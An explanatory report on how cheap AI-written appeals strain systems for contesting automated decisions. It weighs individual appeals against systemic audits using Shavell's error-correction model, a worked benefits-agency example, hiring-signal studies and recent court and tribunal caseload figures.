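# From individual appeals to systemic challenges: correcting AI decisions when adversaries can argue cheaply

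## What does it mean to contest an AI decision?

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to decide who gets a welfare benefit, a loan, a visa or a job interview. Some of those decisions are wrong, and contestation is the general term for how people challenge them and get them corrected. The familiar way is an appeal, in which a person the system refused asks someone to look at the case again. Reviewing an appeal takes a skilled person's time, and until recently so did writing a persuasive one. With AI, people can now write one with almost no effort, whether or not they have a good case. If agencies cannot keep up with the appeals, or keep reversing refusals that were right, they may stop promising everyone an appeal and instead look for errors across many decisions at once.

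An AI decision is a decision about a person that rests on the output of an AI system, whether or not an official signs it off. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes such decisions formally, which helps to show where errors come from. For example, a bank wants to know whether a loan applicant will repay (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0). It cannot observe *y*, so it works from features *x*, such as income and existing debts, and from the probability *p(x)* that *y* = 1 for people with those features. With exact values, it would approve the loan when *p(x)* exceeds a threshold τ. In practice, it has only a trained model's estimate, *p̂*, and recorded features, *x̃*, which may differ from the true ones, so it approves the loan when *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

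An AI decision can be wrong in several ways. The record may be false, so that *x̃* differs from *x*. The model's prediction may not be justified by the record. Or the record and the model may both be sound, but the person is an exception because the features omit a decisive fact. Freiesleben and colleagues match these failures with evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: a wrong recorded value, a disagreement about the person between models that fit the data equally well, or a neglected fact that overrules the prediction. They also distinguish contestability from recourse. Recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and showing the applicant what to change before applying again, such as paying off a debt, while contestability starts from the possibility that the refusal was a mistake.

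With a loan, *y* lies in the future, so a rejected applicant cannot prove today that they would have repaid. Benefit claims are easier to check because entitlement usually depends on facts that already exist, and a reviewer who gathers them can often find the right answer.

Contestability can also cover much more than one person's refusal. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. They use the word for challenges by operators, affected people and third parties, and they count audits among the means. They distinguish individual from collective action, and courts from other channels. An individual appeal, then, is a request by the person affected to have one decision reviewed and changed, while systemic contestation is a challenge to the rule, model or pattern behind many decisions.

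Systemic contestation has four main channels. An aggregate audit re-examines a sample of decisions to estimate how often the system errs and for whom. Error monitoring continuously tracks complaints or outcomes, using statistics to detect signs of a fault. A class challenge is a single legal or administrative proceeding on behalf of everyone affected by the same rule or practice. Public rule comment invites anyone to criticise a decision rule before an agency adopts or changes it.

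Governments had both individual and systemic channels for correcting official decisions long before AI. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) uses Australian administrative law as its model. In Australia, a person affected by an official decision receives notice of it, can request a statement of the findings, evidence and reasons, and can usually start with an internal review by the same agency. Where legislation allows, an outside tribunal may then make a fresh decision on the merits. A court can only check whether the process was lawful and order the agency to decide again. An Ombudsman can also investigate faults that no single case would reveal. Lyons and colleagues expect the same division of labour for algorithms, with appeals for individual redress and audits for biases built into the system. This is only a reasoned expectation, from a short workshop paper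 that draws on the lead author's legal experience.

### A running example

Suppose that a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 300,000 claims a year. All the figures are invented.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved | 196,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| All claims | 291,000 | 9,000 | 300,000 |

The 5,000 are wrongful refusals: the claimants were entitled to approval. The 4,000 are wrongful approvals, which went to people who were not entitled.

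One faulty data match causes 3,000 of the wrongful refusals. The software might, for instance, compare claims with payroll records and attribute a stranger's wages to claimants with a similar name. This is a shared-cause error, one common to many cases. The other 2,000 are case-specific errors, each arising from the facts of one case. One claimant lost a job after the last payroll update; another cares for a relative under an arrangement the form doesn't cover. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the faulty match is a wrong feature value, and many of the case-specific errors are neglected facts that ought to overrule the prediction.

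The system is right 97% of the time, but one in twenty of its refusals is wrong, and an agency that looks only at the refusal letters cannot tell which ones. For every person with good grounds for appeal, 19 others were correctly refused. Many of them will accept the refusal, and some will appeal because they honestly believe the agency made a mistake. A few may be capable adversaries, people who are not entitled to a favourable decision but use AI to produce many persuasive challenges or to fabricate support for them.

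In principle, individual appeals could correct all 5,000 wrongful refusals if every person affected appealed and every reviewer decided correctly. But reviewers would have to discover the same faulty match 3,000 times, and unless somebody connected the cases, the match would keep causing wrongful refusals the next year. Appeals would also not correct the 4,000 wrongful approvals, because the people who received the money would have no reason to appeal. An engineer who repairs the match stops the shared-cause error at its source but does not help the claimant who lost a job.

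### Deciding about a person and making a rule for many

American law made a distinction of this kind more than a century ago, in two disputes over property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the adjoining land. Owners could send in written objections, but the city council fixed each share without hearing the owners. The US Supreme Court ruled in their favor, holding that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a hearing at which they could support their objections "by argument, however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

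By contrast, the Supreme Court required no hearing in *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Colorado's tax authorities had ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and an owner complained that they had offered no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each a direct voice is impracticable. Their protection lies in "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". Holmes distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

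US lawyers still use this distinction to classify government action. A person can have a right to a hearing when the government decides about them individually, which is called adjudication, but there is generally no constitutional right to one when it decides for many people, which is called rulemaking. Statutes often require agencies to invite public comment on rules.

Holmes's distinction rested on how many people a decision affects and whether it depends on facts about each of them. Those two features happened to coincide in 1908 and 1915, but an AI system for benefits separates them, because it affects 300,000 people and still decides each claim on individual grounds. The claimant with a stranger's wages on file has a *Londoner* complaint, and *Bi-Metallic* does not allow the agency to ignore it just because 2,999 others have the same one. But the matching software and the threshold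 are much like the 40% increase. They apply to everyone at once, and quite possibly no official ever adopted them as a rule or asked the public about them.

A dispute in Houston shows how the right to a hearing can apply to algorithmic decisions. The school district rated teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some contracts based on the scores. The private company that designed the system treated its code and methods as trade secrets. According to Lyons and colleagues, twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court in 2017 that the teachers could not meaningfully challenge their scores without that information.

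### What the law gives individuals in late 2026

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that some call it the Kafka provision, and gives its exceptions: the person consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the safeguards in Article 22(3): the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

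That promise in Article 22(3) covers only decisions that rest on consent or a contract. Where a law authorises the automated decision, as it normally would for a public benefits agency, that law has to supply the safeguards, so the claimant's right to appeal would typically come from national legislation. The article is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches when an official takes some part. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be the "decision" if a lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025, it added that the right of access to one's data includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

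Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation. In the consolidated text (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a deployer (the body using the system) bases a decision about a person on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the invented agency would be covered. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human signs the decision, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be based "solely" on the system's output.

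But an explanation does not change a decision by itself, and Article 86 contains no right to a new one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's older point that an accurate account of a decision is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, standard explanation methods, such as showing which change in the inputs would have flipped the result, can at best reveal that the model errs somewhere near the person's case. They do not show that this decision was wrong. The claimant whose file lists a stranger's wages needs to see the wage figure on file instead.

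Article 85 of the Act is closer to systemic contestation. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. The article does not require the authority to reopen the complainant's case.

The amended AI Act leaves unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and left Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 therefore falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply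 only from 2 December 2027. One can argue that the right has existed since August 2026, because Annex III already lists the systems, or that it cannot apply until the classification rules do. Public authorities may have even longer for systems already in service before the high-risk rules start, because their deadline for those systems is 2 August 2030.

Article 22 of the GDPR is still in force in its original form, though changes are under discussion. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025 that, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), would abandon the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi noted with approval that an early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states announced their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October (Council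 of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on a final text must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22(3). The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observed in 2021 that US proposals for regulating algorithmic decisions had largely ignored calls for individual due process and converged on system-wide measures to reduce risk, such as impact assessments and audits. The GDPR combines such measures with individual rights. Kaminski and Urban saw merit in an individual right to contest, including against private companies, and looked for models in existing schemes such as the US procedure for disputing credit card charges. They also found that European regulators had yet to give meaningful guidance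 on what the right to contest involves. Other US scholars, including Evelyn Douek and Aziz Huq, put more weight on the quality of the whole system.

Kaminski and Urban were writing before anyone could generate a competent appeal in seconds. That ability gives agencies a new reason to prefer system-wide correction. In the running example, one investigation of the data match could help 3,000 people, including those who would never have appealed. It would do much less for the 2,000 whose cases went wrong for individual reasons, and it leaves open whether people have a claim to be heard even if that wouldn't change the result. If systemic contestation replaces individual appeals, which errors will agencies still correct, and what will the people they wrongly refused have lost?

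## Why do appeals correct errors, and what changes when arguing is cheap?

An agency could find its wrongful refusals by deciding every refused claim again, but most of that work would only confirm correct refusals. Appeals save the agency work because refused claimants identify which decisions to review. Steven Shavell modeled this idea formally in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He argued that legal systems let losing parties start appeals, instead of having higher courts choose the cases or spending the money on better trials, because losing parties have information about whether the decision was wrong. If mainly people with good cases appeal, the higher court can correct many mistakes while reviewing only a few decisions.

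### How the cost of appealing sorts cases

For this to work, people with bad cases have to stay away, and in Shavell's model the cost of appealing deters them. The model assumes that losing parties know whether the decision was wrong but reviewers do not. Reviewers make mistakes, but they reverse wrong decisions more often than correct ones, so an appeal is worth more to someone with a good case.

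The benefits agency in the running example makes 5,000 wrongful refusals and 95,000 correct ones. Suppose winning an appeal is worth $1,000 to a claimant, and reviewers reverse a wrongful refusal with probability 0.8 and a correct refusal with probability 0.1 (the false reversal rate). The expected value of an appeal is then 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 for a wrongly refused person and 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 for a correctly refused person.

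If an appeal costs $300 in time, travel and advice, it is worthwhile for the 5,000 who were wrongly refused but not for the 95,000 with weak cases. Reviewers reverse 4,000 of those 5,000 refusals, so 1,000 wrongful refusals remain. They make no false reversals because no weak cases reach them. If weak cases did, reviewers would wrongly reverse one in ten.

Any cost between $100 and $800 has the same effect. In general, if *V* is the value of winning, *q* the chance of winning with a good case, *r* the chance with a bad one and *c* the cost of appealing, only people with good cases appeal when

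*rV* < *c* < *qV*.

The state can also move *c* into this range by charging a fee when appealing is so cheap that everyone does it, or paying a subsidy when it is so expensive that nobody does (Shavell, *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, 1996). A suitable fee or subsidy exists as long as *q* is larger than *r*, meaning that reviewers do better than chance.

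The savings can be large. If one review costs the agency $200, hearing the 5,000 appeals costs $1 million, or $250 for each refusal corrected. Reviewing all 100,000 refusals would cost $20 million to find the same 4,000 errors, or $5,000 each.

Real claimants don't fit the model as well. A person whose file contains a stranger's wages may see only a letter with the reason "income too high" and conclude that the agency is right. Others are sure they deserve a benefit that the law doesn't give them. A $300 cost will also stop a wrongly refused person who doesn't have $300, whatever the appeal is worth on average. Shavell recognised that litigants may misjudge their own cases and that they differ from one another, both of which make the sorting less accurate.

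Figures from American courts suggest that this sorting is quite imperfect. Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) reports hundreds of thousands of US appeals a year, about three-quarters of which fail. Under perfect sorting with the probabilities above, only a fifth would fail. So many fail partly because appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's. In Shavell's example, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000 in total, of which the appellant pays $40,000. The appellant will appeal with any chance of success above 16%, although the appeal is worth its full cost only above 40%.

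### What happens when filing is free

AI reduces the appellant's share of the cost but not the rest. If the appellant's $40,000 cost in Shavell's example fell to zero, the appellant would gain from bringing any appeal with some chance of success, but the appeal would still need at least a 24% chance to be worth the remaining $60,000 to society.

In the benefits example, the sorting fails as soon as the cost of an appeal drops below $100. If appealing costs almost nothing, all 100,000 refused claimants have a reason to do it. Reviewers are as accurate as before and still reverse 4,000 wrongful refusals, but they now reverse 9,500 correct ones too. With the 1,000 wrongful refusals they miss, that makes 10,500 errors, more than twice as many as if the agency had allowed no appeals.

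A claimant who can appeal for free also has no reason to stop after one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Almost every wrongly refused person would also eventually win, but the agency would pay about 49,600 people who were not entitled and carry out about half a million reviews.

| | People appealing | Correct reversals | False reversals | Errors among the 100,000 |
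|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Appeal costs $100 to $800 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Free, one attempt | 100,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 10,500 |
| Free, up to seven attempts | 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 49,600 | about 49,600 |

The table leaves out the 4,000 wrongful approvals in the agency's original decisions.

The rows for free appeals show extreme cases, since not everyone would appeal in practice. At a false reversal rate of 10%, appeals do more harm than good only if more than 40,000 of the 95,000 correctly refused people appeal. The calculation for seven attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent, as they would be if each went to a new reviewer who didn't know about the others and made errors more or less at random. If reviewers agree about which cases are weak, or can see the earlier decisions, repeated appeals help an adversary much less.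 An agency can also limit the number of attempts.

### How accurate reviewers have to be

Suppose again that everyone appeals once. Appeals then reduce the total number of errors only if reviewers make fewer than 4,000 false reversals, because they make 4,000 correct ones. The break-even false reversal rate is therefore

4,000 / 95,000 ≈ 4.2%.

If reviewers wrongly reversed 10% of correct refusals, the agency would be better off without appeals. At 1%, they would make 950 false reversals and miss 1,000 wrongful refusals, leaving 1,950 errors instead of the 5,000 there would be without appeals. Both cases involve 100,000 appeals, so whether a flood makes individual appeals untenable depends heavily on how well reviewers can tell good cases from bad ones.

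The break-even rate of 4.2% is low because correct refusals outnumber wrongful ones by 19 to 1, and it falls as the AI system improves. If an engineer repaired the faulty data match, 2,000 wrongful refusals would remain. Reviewers would correct 1,600 of them, and the break-even rate would fall to 1,600 / 95,000, or about 1.7%. Even without the repair, if everyone had seven independent attempts, the false reversal rate on each attempt would have to stay below about 0.8%.

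The analysis so far counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. Many people would reject that assumption for a benefit that someone needs to pay rent. With one free attempt and a 10% false reversal rate, the agency corrects 4,000 wrongful refusals and creates 9,500 wrongful approvals. Ignoring the cost of the reviews, anyone who considers a wrongful refusal more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval should still prefer free appeals to none.

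That cost is the part of the problem that comes from volume alone. At $200 each, 100,000 reviews cost $20 million, the same as reviewing every refusal without waiting for appeals. The agency has lost the information that made appeals cheap, because an appeal is no longer evidence about the case.

More appeals can also make reviewers less accurate. If the agency has 10,000 hours of reviewers' time, it can spend two hours on each of 5,000 appeals but only six minutes on each of 100,000. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on using AI to help decide e-commerce appeals, reports that in a set of 27 real appeals, the 19 successful ones involved 4.9 investigative steps on average, against 2.0 in the others. The sample is tiny, and reviewers may have investigated those cases more thoroughly because they already looked promising. But if a reversal usually takes extra checking, hurried reviewers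 will probably miss good cases, and they may approve bad ones that read well.

AI could make reviews cheaper too. At $10 per automated review, 100,000 appeals would again cost $1 million. The automated reviewer would also have to keep its false reversal rate under 4.2%, even when people use AI to try to fool it.

The obvious response is to charge a fee, and in the example $150 would restore the sorting, at least in theory. Shavell saw substantial obstacles to setting fees correctly, partly because the authorities lack the necessary information. Fees are also a problem for a benefits agency because its claimants are short of money. Shavell instead proposed letting appellants choose a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the full appeal is worth hearing. Appellants with uncertain cases would choose it to avoid the expense of a full appeal. They would lose that incentive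 if AI made the full appeal free for them too, so an agency facing a surge of appeals would probably have to make the preliminary review compulsory.

### Would reviewers draw conclusions from the fact of an appeal?

The model also assumes, rather oddly, that reviewers still read the files when everyone who appeals is in the right. Suppose again that an appeal costs $300 and only the 5,000 wrongly refused people appeal. A reviewer who understands this can grant every appeal without reading the file. But if reviewers do that, all 95,000 correctly refused people will appeal too, because each can expect to get $1,000 by spending $300.

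Edward Schwartz made this objection in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995). He complained that Shavell treated judges as automatons, and argued that rational judges would destroy the separation between good and bad cases. He doubted that there was any stable outcome, even if everyone involved randomized their choices. Shavell had anticipated the problem and suggested that rules of procedure should forbid judges to draw the inference. Schwartz replied that this is "not subgame perfect", which in game theory means that someone would have reason to abandon the plan when the time came to carry it out.

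Schwartz also thought that the model exaggerated the value of appeals, because losing parties in it choose whether to appeal, but the cases that reach the trial courts are fixed. The benefits example has the same gap, since it holds the number of claims at 300,000. If AI makes it easier to file a dishonest appeal, it also makes it easier to file a dishonest first claim.

In his *Reply*, Shavell defended the assumption as a description of how judges behave, saying that they base their decisions on what happened at trial. He had asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that for an appeals judge, citing the fact of the appeal as a reason for the decision would be unseemly, and perhaps an error serious enough to reverse the judgment.

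That seems a reasonable answer for an agency. Its reviewers do not keep the money they save by skipping a file, and a supervisor can check whether they examined the evidence, so the professional norm only has to be strong enough to make them examine it.

When appeals are free, however, reviewers are tempted to reject every appeal. Reviewers who go by the file alone will find 13,500 appeals convincing, 4,000 from wrongly refused people and 9,500 from the rest. A convincing appeal therefore has only a 30% chance of being right. A reviewer who took account of who was appealing, and wanted only to be right as often as possible, would turn down even the convincing ones. All 5,000 wrongful refusals would then stand, as if there were no right of appeal. The norm that Shavell described prevents this, but the agency then has to accept the 9,500 false reversals. A more informative review would be a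 better solution, because a convincing appeal would then be more likely to be right.

Schwartz also pointed out that the state cannot charge people with bad cases more, because it cannot tell who they are. The agency can partly get around this by taking a deposit and returning it to winners, though everyone who appeals must first find the money. If the deposit is $150, a wrongly refused person loses it one time in five, at an average cost of $30, while a correctly refused person loses it nine times in ten, at an average cost of $135, which is more than the $100 an appeal would bring.

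### What a capable adversary gains

AI can do more for a capable adversary than increase the number of appeals. In this model, volume is the easiest problem to deal with, because a fee, a deposit or a limit on attempts can bring the number back down. Imitation is harder to deal with, because if AI helps an undeserving person produce an appeal that looks like a deserving one, perhaps with a forged letter from an employer, the false reversal rate itself goes up.

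Sorting cases by the cost of appealing then becomes harder and finally impossible. With a false reversal rate of 10%, any cost between $100 and $800 keeps out the bad cases but not the good ones. At 50%, the cost has to be between $500 and $800, which few benefit claimants could afford. At 80%, an undeserving appeal is worth as much as a deserving one, so any cost that deters one deters the other. If everyone appealed once, there would be 76,000 false reversals.

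An adversary can also learn from each answer. A claimant who is told that they have not proved they care for a relative knows which document to send, or to forge if they are dishonest. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes people who use disclosed criteria to correct an error from people who use them to game the decision. Later attempts may therefore have a better chance than the first, so 52% for seven attempts could be too low.

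Honest claimants can use the same tools. An AI assistant might notice that the wages on a claimant's file come from a company they never worked for, and tell them to ask for the payroll record. That raises *q*, the chance that a good case wins, without helping a person whose file is accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on whether AI helps people with good cases more than people with bad ones.

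*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises a study of more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with financial companies. After the release of ChatGPT, the share of complaints that a detection tool flagged as AI-assisted rose from nearly zero to about 5%, and companies were more likely to offer relief in response to these complaints. AI may have helped customers explain good cases better than they could have alone, or it may have made weak cases look good. The outcome measure, whether a company offered relief, does not distinguish between the two.

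### Has AI made writing less informative elsewhere?

Economists have studied the same question more closely in hiring, where they can compare a written application with what is known about the applicant. They start from Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. If good workers find it easier to write a careful application, employers can learn something about applicants from the quality of their writing. AI threatens this signal by making a careful application easy for everyone to write.

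Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert tested the idea in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short proposal. A language model rated how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the advertisement. Before AI writing tools were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on bids from $30 to $250. Tailoring also indicated effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted successful completion.

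Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total economic gain from the market fell by only 1%, so the change mainly affected who got the work. Employers had little else to judge ability by, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained about 3% of the differences in it. These results come from a model, and Galdin and Silbert did not observe such a shift in actual hiring.

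*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, examines how employers on the same website responded. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers with certain memberships a button that wrote a tailored letter for them, and employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million bids from the months before and after, and measures tailoring by the overlap in important words between letter and advertisement. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the increase was largest for workers who had previously written generic letters. The link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker weakened by 52%, while the link between the worker's reputation score and that decision became 22% stronger.

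Letters by workers who had not used the tool lost value too. The link between tailoring and contact weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Cui and colleagues took this to mean that employers trusted all letters less, though some of the other workers may have been using GPT-4, which had come out a month earlier. Even so, appeals could have the same problem, with a claimant who writes honestly and without help facing a reviewer who no longer believes well-written letters. Overall hiring and wages did not change noticeably during the study.

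*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most and made letters less informative. The improvements did not lead to more interview invitations, because they were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which matter less to recruiters. Imitation evidently affects decisions only when it extends to the parts of a document that readers rely on.

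*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright, 2026) reports an experiment that tested more directly whether readers make more mistakes when writers can use ChatGPT. In 2023, the researchers asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they did not. Participants wrote first without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged whether the writers were experts, giving 6,440 evaluations in total. ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, but it increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check.

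The average result did not hold for writers from countries where English is not the main language. Among them, ChatGPT helped real experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues had predicted in their model that AI could have either effect, depending on whose writing it improves most. This is a reason to expect gains in appeals from people who have good cases but cannot express them well in the agency's language.

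Science offers a larger example of polished writing that is no longer a reliable sign of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who started using language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The models also reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality, so manuscripts with more complex language now tended to be weaker in substance.

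The hiring studies used the tools of 2023, and today's models write far better and can also collect supporting material. Employers can judge an applicant's ability partly from the effort behind a letter, but benefits reviewers have to decide whether a refusal was wrong, and careful writing was never much of a clue to that. In Shavell's model, the useful signal was that someone had taken the trouble to appeal at all. The hiring evidence therefore bears mainly on imitation, and it suggests that readers will stop trusting the text and look for something harder to fake.

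How much that hurts a wrongly refused person depends on what other evidence the reviewer can check. A reviewer can confirm with an employer that the claimant never worked there, however many machine-written letters have arrived that week. The claimant with the unusual care arrangement may have little to offer except their own account.

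## Is AI already overwhelming appeal systems?

Several courts and tribunals have received many more cases since 2023, and some senior judges blame AI. The increases are much smaller than in the running example, where free filing raised the number of appeals from 5,000 to 100,000. It is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused or whether the new appellants have good cases. Most of the evidence covers challenges to official decisions, whether or not an AI system made them, and some covers employees' claims against employers.

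### A search across 12 countries

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for public services that AI might be straining. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Its definition of "agents" includes ordinary chatbots as well as software that acts by itself.

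The researchers used a language model to search the web for candidate services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, immigration and the courts, and it named 2,288. They kept a service only if AI could plausibly make requests to it easier, if there was evidence that demand had changed, and if a government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. After a person checked the results, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. Officials had attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources had done so in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Another nine concerned benefits and social protection, and others involved public consultations or complaints to regulators.

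In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was language models producing legal-sounding text cheaply. People still did the rest of the work by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They classified 60% of the cases as involving more requests, 90% as involving more complex ones, and half as involving both. Some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

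Limiting the number of appeals would not prevent a 4,000-page letter. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with people without lawyers who draft their claims with AI. But the 90% figure may exaggerate how much of the problem is length and complexity, because officials can often recognise machine-written prose, while an AI-assisted entry in a short online form looks like any other. If many more people file short forms, officials may notice the increase without suspecting AI.

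Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, or to know how common such surges are. They selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI, only 25 of the 84 have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have independently made the same mistake. This argument has some force, but the officials are not fully independent, since they all hear the same news about AI and can easily settle on the same explanation.

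So far, the strain is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for more money, but less disruption than in some earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns. The more serious cases included German social courts, Dutch objections to property tax valuations, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In these services, as in benefits appeals, a successful filing is worth money to the claimant or obliges the authority to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of filing used to keep the numbers down.

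### Judicial review in England and Wales

Finding out whether the new cases are weaker requires a body that assesses every case early and publishes the results. Judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, comes fairly close. Before the court does so, a judge decides at the permission stage whether the claim is strong enough to go ahead.

*Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in January to June 2026, a rate of 5,260 a year. Guy and Tomlinson describe this as a 36% rise on 2025, but their 2025 total of 3,647 implies 44%. Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court, told a meeting in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to help file claims. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as a theory worth testing. They would have expected AI to affect judicial review less than ordinary complaints,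 which cost little or nothing to make.

Lawyers usually tell clients when they think a case is hopeless. If AI lets people file without hearing that advice, we would expect judges to refuse permission more often. Official figures fit that prediction, with judges refusing permission more often in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), than in 2024, according to figures the Ministry published a year earlier.

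| Judicial review applications lodged in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total received | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Reached the permission stage | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Permission granted, at least in part | 310 | 320 |
| Permission refused | 660 | 920 |
| Found "totally without merit" | 120 | 190 |

In the ministry's rounded figures, about 300 more applications reached a judge in 2025 than in 2024, but only about 10 more received permission at this first attempt. Judges granted permission 47 times for every 100 refusals in 2024, and 35 times for every 100 in 2025.

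We would expect this if most of the additional claimants were mistaken about their cases. However, fewer than half of the 2025 applications had reached the permission stage when the ministry published its figures. Some strong claims may never reach it, because a public body that expects to lose can concede first. The figures also don't identify which claimants used AI, so they cannot show that those claimants did worse than others.

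Early results for 2026 do not show a further decline in grants of permission relative to refusals. *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (Smulian, 2026) reported that judges had granted permission for 53 claims from April to June and refused it for 130, or 41 grants for every 100 refusals. At the same stage, the ratio was 35 for claims from the last quarter of 2025 and 77 for those from the last quarter of 2024. These ratios are based on small numbers, and most of the 1,300 new claims were still waiting for a decision.

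Something other than AI could also explain the increase. In New Law Journal's *Latest figures show judicial review surge* (2026), the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said that cases about education, housing and homelessness had largely driven it. Such claims would rise if councils refused help to more people. That might not explain why so many more of the claims fail, unless the additional refusals were mostly lawful.

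### Benefits, employment and immigration

Appeals over benefits are the closest real equivalent to the running example. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the British tribunal for social security received 46,000 appeals in April to June 2026, up from 30,000 a year earlier. Appeals over the main disability benefit rose by 52%, and appeals over Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, rose by 48%. The tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the cases it decided at a hearing, the same share as a year earlier.

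The success rate does not show whether the new appeals are as good as the old ones, because the tribunal had hardly begun to decide them. The average case it closed was 37 weeks old, so it had arrived in about August 2025, before the numbers began to climb. The results over the next year will be more informative. If 60% of both the original 30,000 appeals and the additional 16,000 deserve to succeed, the success rate will stay where it is. If none of the additional appeals deserves to succeed and the tribunal recognises this, the rate will fall to 18,000 out of 46,000, or 39%.

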